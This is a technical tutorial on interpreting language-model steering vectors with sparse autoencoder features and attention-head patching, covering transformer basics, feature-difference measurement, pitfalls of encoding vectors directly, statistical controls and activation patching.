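# Using sparse autoencoder features and attention attribution to interpret reasoning in language models

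## Background: activations, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. A large language model does this by computing long vectors of numbers, called activations, at every word of the text. Researchers can record these vectors and change them while the model runs, and some changes improve the model's answers. In *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang and Lei (2026) added one fixed vector to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Its accuracy on a test of deductive logic rose by two to six percentage points, depending on how they sampled its text.

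A higher score doesn't show how the vector raised it. The vector might strengthen some step of inference inside the model, or it might just push the model towards the phrasing of careful argument or make it follow the instructions more closely. Sparse autoencoders and attention attribution help to investigate the cause. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features that people can try to name. Attention attribution divides an effect among the attention heads, which carry information from one word to another.

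### How a transformer produces the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total at each position that every layer of the model reads from and adds to. The layers form a stack, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, and each contains an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. If $h^{\ell}$ is the residual stream entering layer $\ell$, then

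$$h^{\ell,\text{mid}} = h^{\ell} + \text{Attn}(h^{\ell}), \qquad h^{\ell+1} = h^{\ell,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(h^{\ell,\text{mid}}).$$

These equations leave out the normalisation that rescales the vector before each block. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It converts the logits into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

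Both equations only add, so the residual stream's value at any layer is the initial embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A vector that an experimenter adds at layer 13 is therefore still present at layer 30, unless some component in between cancels it.

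Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. Each attention block contains many heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the residual stream at position $i$ by three weight matrices to obtain a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a softmax turns the comparisons into an attention pattern, a set of weights that sum to one:

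$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The output matrix $W_O$ maps the weighted average of values to a vector the size of the residual stream, which the head adds to the stream at position $i$. In a prompt that ends "copper is a metal, so copper", a head at the last word might put most of its weight on "metal" and copy information from there to the last position.

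Elhage and colleagues split an attention head's computation into two circuits. The queries and keys make up the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The values and the output matrix make up the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there. A vector added to the residual stream can change what a head copies from the same word, or make it attend to a different word while its copying rule stays the same.

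The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The entries of the vector between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons.

### Why an activation is hard to read

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) describes a neuron in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores them as nearly perpendicular directions in the same activation space, which causes some interference between them.

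The residual stream is even harder to interpret. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so its individual coordinates have no special meaning. Many neurons also have to share its dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, by their count, the earlier layers contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Interpreting an activation therefore requires finding meaningful directions, which the architecture doesn't identify.

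### Steering vectors

An activation intervention changes a model's internal activations while it runs and leaves its weights alone. The commonest kind adds a steering vector $s$ to the residual stream:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha s .$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. The experimenter also chooses a layer, usually near the middle of the model, and the positions at which to add the vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes an early method, Activation Addition, which took the difference between the activations of two prompts and added it at one token position. Its successor, Contrastive Activation Addition, averages this difference over many pairs of prompts and adds the result at every position during generation.

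Steering strengths do not carry over from one model to another, because the size of activations differs between models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured an average variance per dimension of about 0.01 in a Llama model and several thousand in a Gemma model from Google. They therefore scale each addition by the length of $h$. Within one model, Wang and Lei found, as most steering work does, that a moderate strength helps and a large one does damage.

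The simplest way to obtain $s$ is to collect a set of examples $D_+$ that show the wanted behaviour and a set $D_-$ that do not, and to subtract the mean activations:

$$s = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} h(x).$$

For reasoning, $D_+$ might hold runs that reached the right conclusion and $D_-$ runs that failed. The sets can be small; *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses 50 synthetic examples in each. When there are no natural opposites, a common workaround, given in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), is to subtract the mean over the whole dataset instead. The vector captures any average difference between the two sets, so if successful runs are also longer or contain more connectives, $s$ will reflect length and connectives too.

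The other common source is a linear probe, a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart from their activations. It computes

$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $p$ is the estimated probability that $h$ belongs to $D_+$. After training, the weight vector $\theta$ serves as $s$. Wang and Lei built their reasoning vectors this way.

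The mean difference and a linear classifier can give quite different vectors. For example, suppose two classes differ by 2 units along each of two dimensions, but examples within a class vary a lot along the first (variance 4) and very little along the second (variance 0.25). The mean difference is (2, 2). The Fisher discriminant, a standard classifier, divides each difference by the variance and gives (0.5, 8), which lies almost entirely along the second dimension. This is sensible for detection, because the first dimension gives little information about which class a single example belongs to. But turning a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other requires moving along both dimensions.

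Sadeghi and Becker tested whether this matters in practice. They built a continuous family of directions running from a regularised version of the discriminant to the mean difference, and compared them at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. In all three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was not the one that best changed it. Directions closer to the mean difference steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Neither concept is a form of reasoning, and the directions were computed by formula, so the result does not show that a trained probe is a poor source for a reasoning vector. It does show that a probe's accuracy does not predict what adding its weights to the residual stream will do. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in their survey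 *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, that decoding a property from an activation with a classifier does not show that the model uses that property.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train separately on activations saved from one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a given layer. The model itself stays frozen. The SAE's task is to reproduce each activation from a small number of active parts. It has an encoder,

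$$z = \phi\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big),$$

a decoder,

$$\hat h = \sum_j z_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and a training loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j| .$$

The function $\phi$ is typically a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $z_j$ is the activity of one SAE feature, and $d_j$ is the direction that the feature contributes. The loss penalizes both reconstruction error and feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the activity penalty. The dictionary is designed to have many more directions than the activation has numbers, usually 16 to 128 times as many according to Zhang and colleagues. An activation of 4,000 numbers would then have at least 64,000 features, nearly all of them at zero on any given token.

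For example, suppose an activation is $h = (3, 1.3)$ and an SAE has three features with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder uses the same three directions, $b_{\text{dec}} = (1, 1)$, and every encoder bias is $-0.5$. Subtracting $b_{\text{dec}}$ from $h$ leaves $(2, 0.3)$, whose dot products with the three directions are 2, 0.3 and $-0.96$. Adding the biases gives 1.5, $-0.2$ and $-1.46$. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so $z = (1.5, 0, 0)$. The decoder returns $\hat h = (1, 1) + 1.5 \times (1, 0) = (2.5, 1)$.

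The difference $h - \hat h = (0.5, 0.3)$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the features leave out. With $\lambda = 1$ the loss is $0.34 + 1.5 = 1.84$. Using two active features, with $z = (2, 0.3, 0)$, would reconstruct the activation exactly but raise the loss to 2.3, so training favors the single active feature despite its error.

A small steering change can fall below the encoder's threshold. Adding $s = (0, 1)$ to the same activation at strength 1 raises the second feature from 0 to 0.8. At strength 0.1, the activation still changes, but the second feature stays at 0 and the whole change goes into the reconstruction error.

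SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. A TopK SAE, for example, drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest activations. SAEs became popular in 2023, when Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reported splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the same idea to residual streams and other parts of the model. Training SAEs for a large model takes a lot of compute because each layer normally needs its own, so many researchers download a public set. Wang and Lei used one called Llama Scope.

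Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as a pair of directions. The encoder direction determines when the feature is active, and the decoder direction is what the feature adds to the residual stream when it is. A decoder direction can therefore serve as a steering vector. Anthropic used a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature this way in 2024, and the resulting chatbot brought the bridge into every reply. However, a large comparison found that plain prompting worked better than SAE features for steering towards a concept chosen in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that nobody specified beforehand. Working out what an unexplained steering vector has changed is a task of this kind.

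### How features get their labels

Training produces numbered features without names. In the standard procedure for naming them, as Peng and colleagues describe it, researchers gather passages on which a feature is highly active and passages on which it is not, then ask a language model what the active ones have in common. To score the answer, a language model marks further passages for the proposed concept, and the researchers check how well its marks match the feature's activity. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts such descriptions for many open models, and Wang and Lei took their labels from it. People also label features by hand. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues did this by looking at the contexts in which a feature was active and the output tokens it promoted, and they generally found human labels more reliable than automated ones.

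A label based on the passages that activate a feature describes when the feature is active. Liu and Deng object that such a label leaves out what the feature does, meaning how the model's computation would change if someone switched it off. Their method computes each feature's effect on output tokens directly from the weights. In two Gemma-2 models, only about a quarter of features promoted a coherent cluster of tokens, a share that depends on thresholds Liu and Deng chose. Many of the remaining features may have effects that example passages would not show, such as changing where the next layer's heads attend.

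### Deduction, induction and abduction

"Logical reasoning" covers several activities. Wang and Lei follow a division that goes back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce.

Deduction means drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true. For example, if all metals conduct electricity and copper is a metal, then copper conducts electricity. Wang and Lei use the JustLogic dataset for deduction. The model is given a paragraph and a statement, and must decide whether the statement is true, false or uncertain.

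Induction means inferring a general rule from particular cases. For example, ants, bees and beetles all have six legs, so we infer that all insects do. The rule goes beyond the evidence, and a new case could overturn it. The dataset used for induction is DEER, in which the model has to write out a rule in words.

Abduction means inferring the explanation that best fits an observation. For example, if the kitchen window is broken and a cricket ball is lying on the floor, somebody probably hit the ball through the window. In ART, the third dataset, the model chooses the more plausible of two hypotheses.

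The scores on these datasets are not comparable. Wang and Lei count correct answers for deduction and abduction, but for induction they use METEOR, a machine translation measure that compares the generated text with a reference answer. A steering vector could raise the METEOR score by bringing the model's wording closer to the reference. Even for deduction, the model could reach the correct answer from surface cues in the paragraph.

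### Three questions to keep apart

Running the model with and without the steering vector and comparing the SAE's feature activations shows which features change when the vector is added. This comparison takes little compute and usually turns up many features, some with suggestive labels, but it doesn't show whether those changes affect the model's answer.

Finding out which of those changes affect the answer takes an experiment on the features themselves, such as undoing one change while leaving the others in place. Even an edit that changes the output may not show how the model normally produces it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a case from 2024 in which an edit changed a model's output through a component that is normally inactive. Conversely, removing a feature that the model does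 use may have no visible effect, because another pathway compensates for the loss.

A feature may affect a model's answers to reasoning problems without representing logic. For example, a feature that is active on the word "therefore" will be active throughout a set of deductive arguments, and boosting it may well change the answers, even though it represents only a word. Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for tests that vary the wording and the required inference independently. A feature for deduction should stay active when the same argument appears in different words, and be inactive when "therefore" introduces something that does not follow from what came before.

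## Measuring which features an intervention changes

Comparing a steered run with an unsteered one takes six steps:

1. Run the model twice on the same prompts, once unchanged and once with the vector added. Save the residual stream at one layer, at or after the layer where the vector goes in.
2. Pass both sets of activations through the same SAE encoder.
3. Average each feature's activity over tokens and prompts, separately for each run.
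4. Subtract the unsteered average from the steered one.
5. Rank the features by the size of the difference.
6. Inspect the features at the top of the list, using their labels and the tokens on which they changed.

For feature $j$ the result is

$$\Delta_j = \bar z_j^{\,\text{steered}} - \bar z_j^{\,\text{unsteered}} .$$

Wang and Lei used much the same procedure. They added their reasoning vectors at layer 13, encoded activations from layer 14, averaged and subtracted, then looked up the labels of the five features with the largest differences. They compared the original and refined versions of each vector, so these five are the features the refinement changed most.

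The runs with and without the intervention have to go through the same SAE, because a feature's index has no meaning in another SAE's dictionary. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a model that writes out its reasoning with the same model answering directly, and trained a separate SAE for each mode. They could rank features by total activity within a mode, but they couldn't subtract one mode's feature activity from the other's.

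### Fixed text or free generation

When the model writes freely, the vector changes the wording, and different words activate different features. The altered words also become context for everything the model writes next, as *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) points out. If a vector makes the model write "therefore" more often, the feature for that word will have a higher average activation in the steered run, even if the vector doesn't change the feature's activation at any given word.

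Teacher forcing avoids this problem. The experimenter feeds both runs the same text, so every difference between them comes from the vector. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used this method in *What Drives Representation Steering?* to study vectors that make chat models refuse or accept requests. They ran the analysis on responses from the steered model, then repeated it on responses from the unsteered model. Neither text is neutral, because one run always processes sentences it would not have generated. A change in a feature is therefore a safer finding if it occurs in the same direction on both texts than if it occurs on only one.

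Researchers can also measure the effect of the wording alone by feeding steered text back through the model with the steering vector switched off. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) did this in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, using 896 continuations of 32 tokens that Gemma-2-2B wrote under each vector. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) describes a similar second pass, which checked whether steered sentences had the intended tense.

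These measurements add up. Let $\bar z_s(y)$ be a feature's average activity when the steered model reads text $y$, and $\bar z_0(y)$ its average when the unsteered model reads it. If $y_s$ is the text that the steered model wrote and $y_0$ the text that the unsteered model wrote, then

$$\underbrace{\bar z_s(y_s) - \bar z_0(y_0)}_{\text{free generation}} = \underbrace{\bar z_s(y_s) - \bar z_0(y_s)}_{\text{direct change}} + \underbrace{\bar z_0(y_s) - \bar z_0(y_0)}_{\text{change in wording}} .$$

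For example, the "therefore" feature might average 0.2 in the unsteered run, 0.9 when the unsteered model reads the steered text, and 1.0 in the steered run. The total rise between the two runs is 0.8, of which 0.7 comes from the change in wording and 0.1 from the vector's direct effect. Using $y_0$ as the fixed text can give a somewhat different split, which is another reason to try both. The direct effect is the better starting point for studying how a vector acts inside the model. The change in wording still matters for reasoning, because a model that writes out its steps can use them later.

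### Which layer and which tokens

With fixed text, the residual stream at the layer where the vector is added changes by exactly $\alpha s$ at each steered position. One layer later, the difference also includes whatever that layer's attention heads and MLP added in response. Wang and Lei chose layer 14 because they expected it to give the clearest view of the direct changes. At layer 25, the model's response would make up more of the difference, but the experimenter couldn't tell from that difference which layer had produced the response.

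*Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which treats prompting as a form of steering, separates the effect accumulated over all the layers so far from the contribution of one layer. It measures the accumulated effect by comparing a response's activations with those from a fully unsteered run. To isolate one layer's contribution, it feeds that layer the steered activations from the layer before and replaces only the steering prompt's activations with unsteered ones. For an added vector, the nearest equivalent is to compare what each attention block or MLP adds to the residual stream in the steered and unsteered runs, which requires an SAE for that component.

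Which tokens to average over depends on where the vector is added. Wang and Koehn (2026), in *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, steered a Gemma model towards particular languages by adding a vector only at the last position of the prompt. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the rest of the prompt can't change, and averaging over a 200-token prompt would give only 1/200 of the change at the last position. Even when the same vector is added at every position, its size relative to the activations can vary. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the average activation length in a Qwen model is 1,577 on prompt tokens and about 840 on generated ones, so the vector is nearly twice as large relative to the activations in the response. Averaging separately over the prompt and the response would show whether this matters.

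Averages can also give long texts too much weight. To find features of a language, Wang and Koehn averaged over the tokens in each sentence and then over sentences, so that every sentence counted equally. Pooling all the tokens would give the longest responses the most weight, which is a problem if steering makes responses longer. An average also can't distinguish a feature that rises by 5 on one token in a hundred from one that rises by 0.05 on every token. A feature for drawing a conclusion would probably be the first kind, so it helps to record how often a feature is active as well as its mean.

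### Thresholds and steering strength

Doubling the strength of a vector does not necessarily double the changes in features. A feature's pre-activation is the number the encoder computes for it before the ReLU. For example, three features might have pre-activations of (0.5, −0.8, 1.2) on one token, and the vector might add (0.4, 0.5, −1.5) to them.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
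| Pre-activation without the vector | 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Activity without the vector | 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Pre-activation at strength 1 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Change in activity at strength 1 | 0.4 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Pre-activation at strength 2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| Change in activity at strength 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.2 |

Only feature 1 changes in proportion to the strength. Feature 2 seems unaffected at strength 1 and becomes active at strength 2, although the vector pushes it up at both strengths. Feature 3 reaches zero at strength 1 and can't fall further. Its change is the largest at strength 1, three times that of feature 1, but at strength 2 it is only one and a half times that of feature 1.

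Other SAE designs make the jumps larger. A JumpReLU SAE sets a feature to zero until its pre-activation reaches a threshold, then outputs the full pre-activation. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) used a JumpReLU SAE with thresholds from 1.12 to 9.86, so a small increase in pre-activation could take a feature from 0 to nearly 10. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest features and sets the rest to zero. If the SAE in the example kept only its largest feature, feature 3 would be active without the vector and feature 1 with it. Feature 1 would appear to rise from 0 to 0.9, although its pre-activation rose by only 0.4.

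For this reason, a comparison at one strength can mislead. It is better to compare several strengths, including the one at which the model's accuracy peaked, and to plot each feature's change against strength. Chalnev and colleagues set the strength separately for each vector, raising it until the model's prediction loss on text was 0.5 above its normal value, because some directions need much more strength than others to have a large effect. Very high strengths also push activations outside the range on which the SAE was trained, so a growing part of the change may end up in the reconstruction error.

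### Ranking and inspecting the changes

Ranking features by plain difference favours those that are highly active everywhere. For example, Chalnev and colleagues steered with the decoder direction of a feature for months. The feature that changed most, by 4.58, was active on 45% of tokens and had no clear meaning. A feature for the number two was second, at 1.38, and most of the others in the top ten concerned digits and years. These changes make sense because the month feature was active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next.

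Ranking by ratio has the opposite bias. A feature that goes from 20 to 22 has a difference of 2 and a ratio of 1.1, while one that goes from 0.01 to 0.3 has a difference of 0.29 and a ratio of 30. The second might be a rare and specific concept, or it might be noise on a handful of tokens. Wang and Lei combined the two approaches for a related task, selecting features that distinguish successful from failed reasoning. They divided each feature's mean squared activity in successful runs by its mean squared activity in failed runs, kept the features with the highest ratios (the top tenth, for example), and then took those with the largest mean activity. The ratio removes features that are active regardless of success, and the final step removes those that are barely active.

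Whichever score they use, researchers should rank features by absolute size and keep the sign, as Wang and Koehn did. A vector could improve deduction by weakening a feature for guesswork, and a list of the most boosted features would omit that feature. If the SAE's decoder directions differ in length, $z_j \lVert d_j \rVert$ is a fairer basis for comparing features than the activity $z_j$ alone, because it is the length of a feature's contribution to the residual stream. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) uses this quantity to match the size of its interventions.

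Researchers should check where a feature activates as well as its label, because labels come from passages of ordinary text and a steered model may activate the feature where it would normally be inactive. For example, if a steering vector increases a feature labelled "logical conclusions" mainly on line breaks, the label poorly describes the vector's effect.

### Why encoding the steering vector itself misleads

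Mayne and colleagues showed that passing a steering vector straight through the SAE, though quicker than doing the two runs, can produce a list of features that is almost entirely an artefact. They encoded a steering vector for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, from layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B, and then encoded a vector of zeros for comparison. Features 4888 and 15603 were the most active for both, at 95.04 and 36.34 for the steering vector and 89.06 and 35.94 for the zero vector. The same two features were also the most active for the other six behaviours the researchers tried, including sycophancy and refusal.

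The cause is the encoder's bias terms. Training sets them to suit full-sized activations, and a steering vector is much shorter than an activation, so the biases swamp it. When the experimenter compares two runs at the edited layer, the biases cancel before the ReLU:

$$\big[W_{\text{enc}}(h + \alpha s - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big] - \big[W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big] = \alpha W_{\text{enc}} s .$$

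When the vector is encoded alone, the encoder's constant terms don't cancel out. In the example above, the vector contributed (0.4, 0.5, −1.5) to the three features. If the constant terms are (−0.2, −0.7, 2.0), encoding the vector directly gives (0.2, −0.2, 0.5) before the ReLU and (0.2, 0, 0.5) after it. Feature 3 then appears to be the most active, even though the vector suppresses it.

Making the vector longer does not solve this. Ordinary activations have a component that is present regardless of the text. This component is strongly negative along the direction of feature 4888, and the SAE has a bias of 86.2 to offset it. The steering vector lacks this component because it was computed by subtracting one set of activations from another, and scaling the vector cannot restore it. The vector therefore lies outside the SAE's training distribution at any length.

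A second problem is that steering vectors push some features down, but an SAE with a ReLU cannot output negative activations. Mayne and colleagues encoded the positive and negative prompts behind each of their seven vectors and took the 100 features that differed most. Depending on the behaviour, 44 to 58 of these were more active on the negative prompts. Encoding the steering vector directly misses these features and can also make other features look active when they are not. For example, feature 14004 was active on the negative corrigibility prompts, so the vector pointed away from it. Feature 3517 points in nearly the opposite direction to 14004 (a cosine similarity of −0.82, where −1 means exactly opposite), so direct encoding made it look active, although it was almost never active on either kind of prompt.

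Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding the two sets of prompts separately and then subtracting the results, which introduces two reconstruction errors instead of one. This method describes what went into the vector, which may differ from what the vector does on a particular text, as measured by comparing steered and unsteered runs. Mayne and colleagues also noted that the same vector might lower one feature where that feature is active and raise an opposing feature elsewhere, in which case no single list of features would describe it in every context.

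Later work has tried to repair direct encoding instead. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, studied task vectors, which make a model perform a simple task, such as giving antonyms, without examples in the prompt. Encoding these vectors directly produced mostly irrelevant features, and the vectors rebuilt from those features had a weaker effect. So they used the SAE's feature weights only as a starting point. They steered the model with the vector rebuilt from these weights, and adjusted the weights to keep the loss on the task low while penalising the total weight. This cut the number of active features by 50–80% and preserved the effect. The small set of features that remains can reproduce the vector's effect on that task, but the original vector may well contain others that the task doesn't reveal.

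Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, changed the training data. They paired each activation from the positive examples with its nearest neighbour among the negative ones, subtracted one from the other, and trained a small SAE on the differences. Its decoder has no bias term, so it rebuilds each difference using only learned directions. Because these directions are learned from differences, they can represent a decrease in something as well as an increase. This design deals with both problems that Mayne and colleagues found. To label each direction, the researchers steered the model with it and had a language model describe how the text changed. Removing the refusal-related directions from a vector for unsafe responses changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. A drawback is that every vector needs its own training run and labels, and the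 results are not in a public database. The datasets covered medical questions and unsafe requests, so the researchers did not test the method on a reasoning vector.

A third approach allows features to be negative. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) describes an SAE that keeps the feature activations with the largest absolute values, whatever their sign. One of its features was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". In the paper's tests on four language models, this SAE reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that AbsTopK reconstructed activations worse than TopK on a small language model and a vision model, and suggests differences in training as the reason. Signed features would address only the missing negatives. A steering vector would still lack the component that ordinary activations share. Comparing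 two runs remains more dependable for explaining a vector with public SAEs and their labels.

### Comparing whole runs

Sometimes the question is how similar two runs are overall, for example whether a deduction vector and an induction vector lead to the same pattern of features. Wang and Lei used an overlap score for this. If $x_i(k)$ and $x_j(k)$ are the average activities of feature $k$ in runs $i$ and $j$, then

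$$S(i,j) = \frac{2\sum_k \min\big(x_i(k),\, x_j(k)\big)}{\sum_k x_i(k) + \sum_k x_j(k)} .$$

The score is 1 when the averages are identical and 0 when the runs share no active features. It is the Bray–Curtis similarity, which ecologists use to compare the species at two sites. If run A has averages (4, 1, 0) and run B has (2, 1, 3), the smaller values for each feature are 2, 1 and 0, which sum to 3. The runs' totals are 5 and 6, so $S = \frac{2 \times 3}{5 + 6} = 6/11 \approx 0.55$.

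The score depends on the overall level of activity. A third run with activity (8, 2, 0), exactly twice that of run A, has an overlap with A of only 0.67, although the features and their proportions are the same. A feature that is always active raises the score. Adding a fourth feature with an average of 50 to both A and B raises their overlap from 0.55 to 0.95. Wang and Lei compared only the top 100 features, which can still include features that are always active. By this measure, they found that deductive and inductive runs overlap more with each other than either does with abductive runs.

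The score uses averages, so it can also be high for two runs that never activate a feature on the same token. It compares total activity, most of which would occur without steering. Comparing only the changes requires scoring increases and decreases separately, because the formula doesn't work with negative numbers.

### Controls

Any intervention on the residual stream will change some features, so the changes need to be compared with a baseline. The simplest baseline is to add a random vector of the same norm at the same layer and positions. If a feature changes just as much under random vectors, its change is not evidence about reasoning.

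Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, examined how much such controls can establish. They studied a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B and measured its effect on the model's answers, but the same control vectors would serve for features. Equal length, they argue, doesn't mean equal disturbance. For a small vector $cv$, the average shift in the model's predictions on neutral text, measured as a KL divergence (a standard distance between probability distributions), is roughly

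$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, c^2\, v^{\top} F v ,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to movement in each direction. A random vector may point where the model is insensitive, and it then makes an easy opponent. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of every vector until $\kappa$ was about 0.1. Even so, random directions produced on average 26.5% of the real vector's effect.

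None of the 320 random directions did as well as the real vector, but this is a weak test because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any given vector and to the directions in which activations normally vary. Stricter controls use directions that reflect some of the model's structure. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* replaces each chosen feature's direction with the decoder directions of 20 other features from the same SAE. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses differences between randomly chosen activations, which vary in the same way as real steering vectors but don't correspond to a concept.

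Luo and colleagues also rebuilt their vector after flipping the sign of the difference for randomly chosen pairs, which swaps the positive and negative examples in those pairs. Four of 320 such vectors outperformed the original. All four had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, so the flipping had left most of the original direction in place. A control vector this similar to the original can't test whether the original is special. Studies that use this kind of control should report the cosine similarities.

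If a politeness steering vector built in the same way as the deduction vector raises the same features, those features probably reflect steering in general. For a reasoning vector, the most useful comparisons are with vectors for properties easily confused with reasoning, such as longer answers, formal wording or following the requested format. It also helps to include a vector with a known effect, such as one that makes the model write in French. If the procedure doesn't find features for French, its failure to find features for logic is only weak evidence that the intervention didn't change them.

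Features rank at the top partly by luck, so their changes will look larger on the prompts used to select them than on new ones. Wang and Koehn chose their features on 500 sets of translated sentences, tuned the intervention strength on other examples and measured accuracy on a third group. For a reasoning vector, the new prompts should ideally come from a different dataset, because prompts from the same one share a layout and stock phrases, and a feature for the layout would still show a large change.

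The last control corrects for testing many features at once. In an SAE with 16,384 features, testing each at the 5% level will flag about 820 by chance if the vector has no effect. The Holm correction, which Luo and colleagues used for a handful of tests, sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. With 16,384 features, the smallest p-value must be no more than about 0.000003. If the p-values come from ranking the real vector among random ones, getting one that small requires more than 327,000 random vectors. Another method takes less compute. It divides each feature's change by its typical change under random vectors, then records the largest scaled change that each random vector produces in any feature. A feature's scaled change under the real vector counts only if it exceeds 95%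 of those maxima.

Testing whether a change differs from zero is much less informative. When the text is fixed, the intervention injects the same vector every time, which can shift thousands of features by tiny but very consistent amounts. Nearly all of these shifts would be statistically significant, with or without a correction for multiple comparisons.

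## Finding the attention heads that carry the effect

A ranked list of features describes how the residual stream changes at one layer, but not how that change reaches the answer. The model gives its answer at the last position, often hundreds of tokens after the premises, and only attention can carry information across that distance. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each layer, and a vector added to the residual stream enters every head in later layers.

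### Why attention weights are not enough

The quickest check is to plot each head's attention pattern with and without the vector and compare the two, though the patterns reflect only the QK circuit. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the OV circuit the opaque half of attention because value vectors can't be read from a plot. A token that gets 0.1 of a head's attention and has a large value vector contributes more to the head's output than a token that gets 0.7 and has a value vector close to zero. That output affects the answer only if a later component responds to it.

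*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) traces how evidence in a prompt shifts a model's answer, and it transfers a head's attention pattern and its output between runs separately. One head in layer 10 had a contrast of 0.42 in attention between two regions of the prompt, which would look striking on a plot. Transferring only the pattern gave a match of 0.35 with the full effect, while transferring only the output gave 0.88. In prompts that arranged the evidence differently, both transfers had substantial effects. A visible change in a head's attention pattern is therefore a reason to test the head, but the test may well show that the pattern hardly mattered.

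### Patching and freezing

Activation patching replaces one component's activation with its value from another run and measures the change in output. To study steering, the experimenter runs the model on the same fixed text with and without the vector, stores every head's output from both runs, and picks a measure such as the logit difference between "true" and "false". There are then two ways to patch a head:

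- Put its unsteered output into the steered run. The drop in the logit difference is the part of the effect that the model loses without this head's change.
- Put its steered output into the unsteered run. The rise is the part that this head's change can produce without the others.

Suppose steering raises the logit difference from −1 to 3, a total effect of 4. The first patch lowers the steered run's logit difference to 2, which removes a quarter of the effect. The second raises the unsteered run's to −0.5, which recovers an eighth of it. This suggests that the head works together with others, because its change has a larger effect when the other heads have changed too. A small loss and a large gain would instead suggest that other heads supply the same information.

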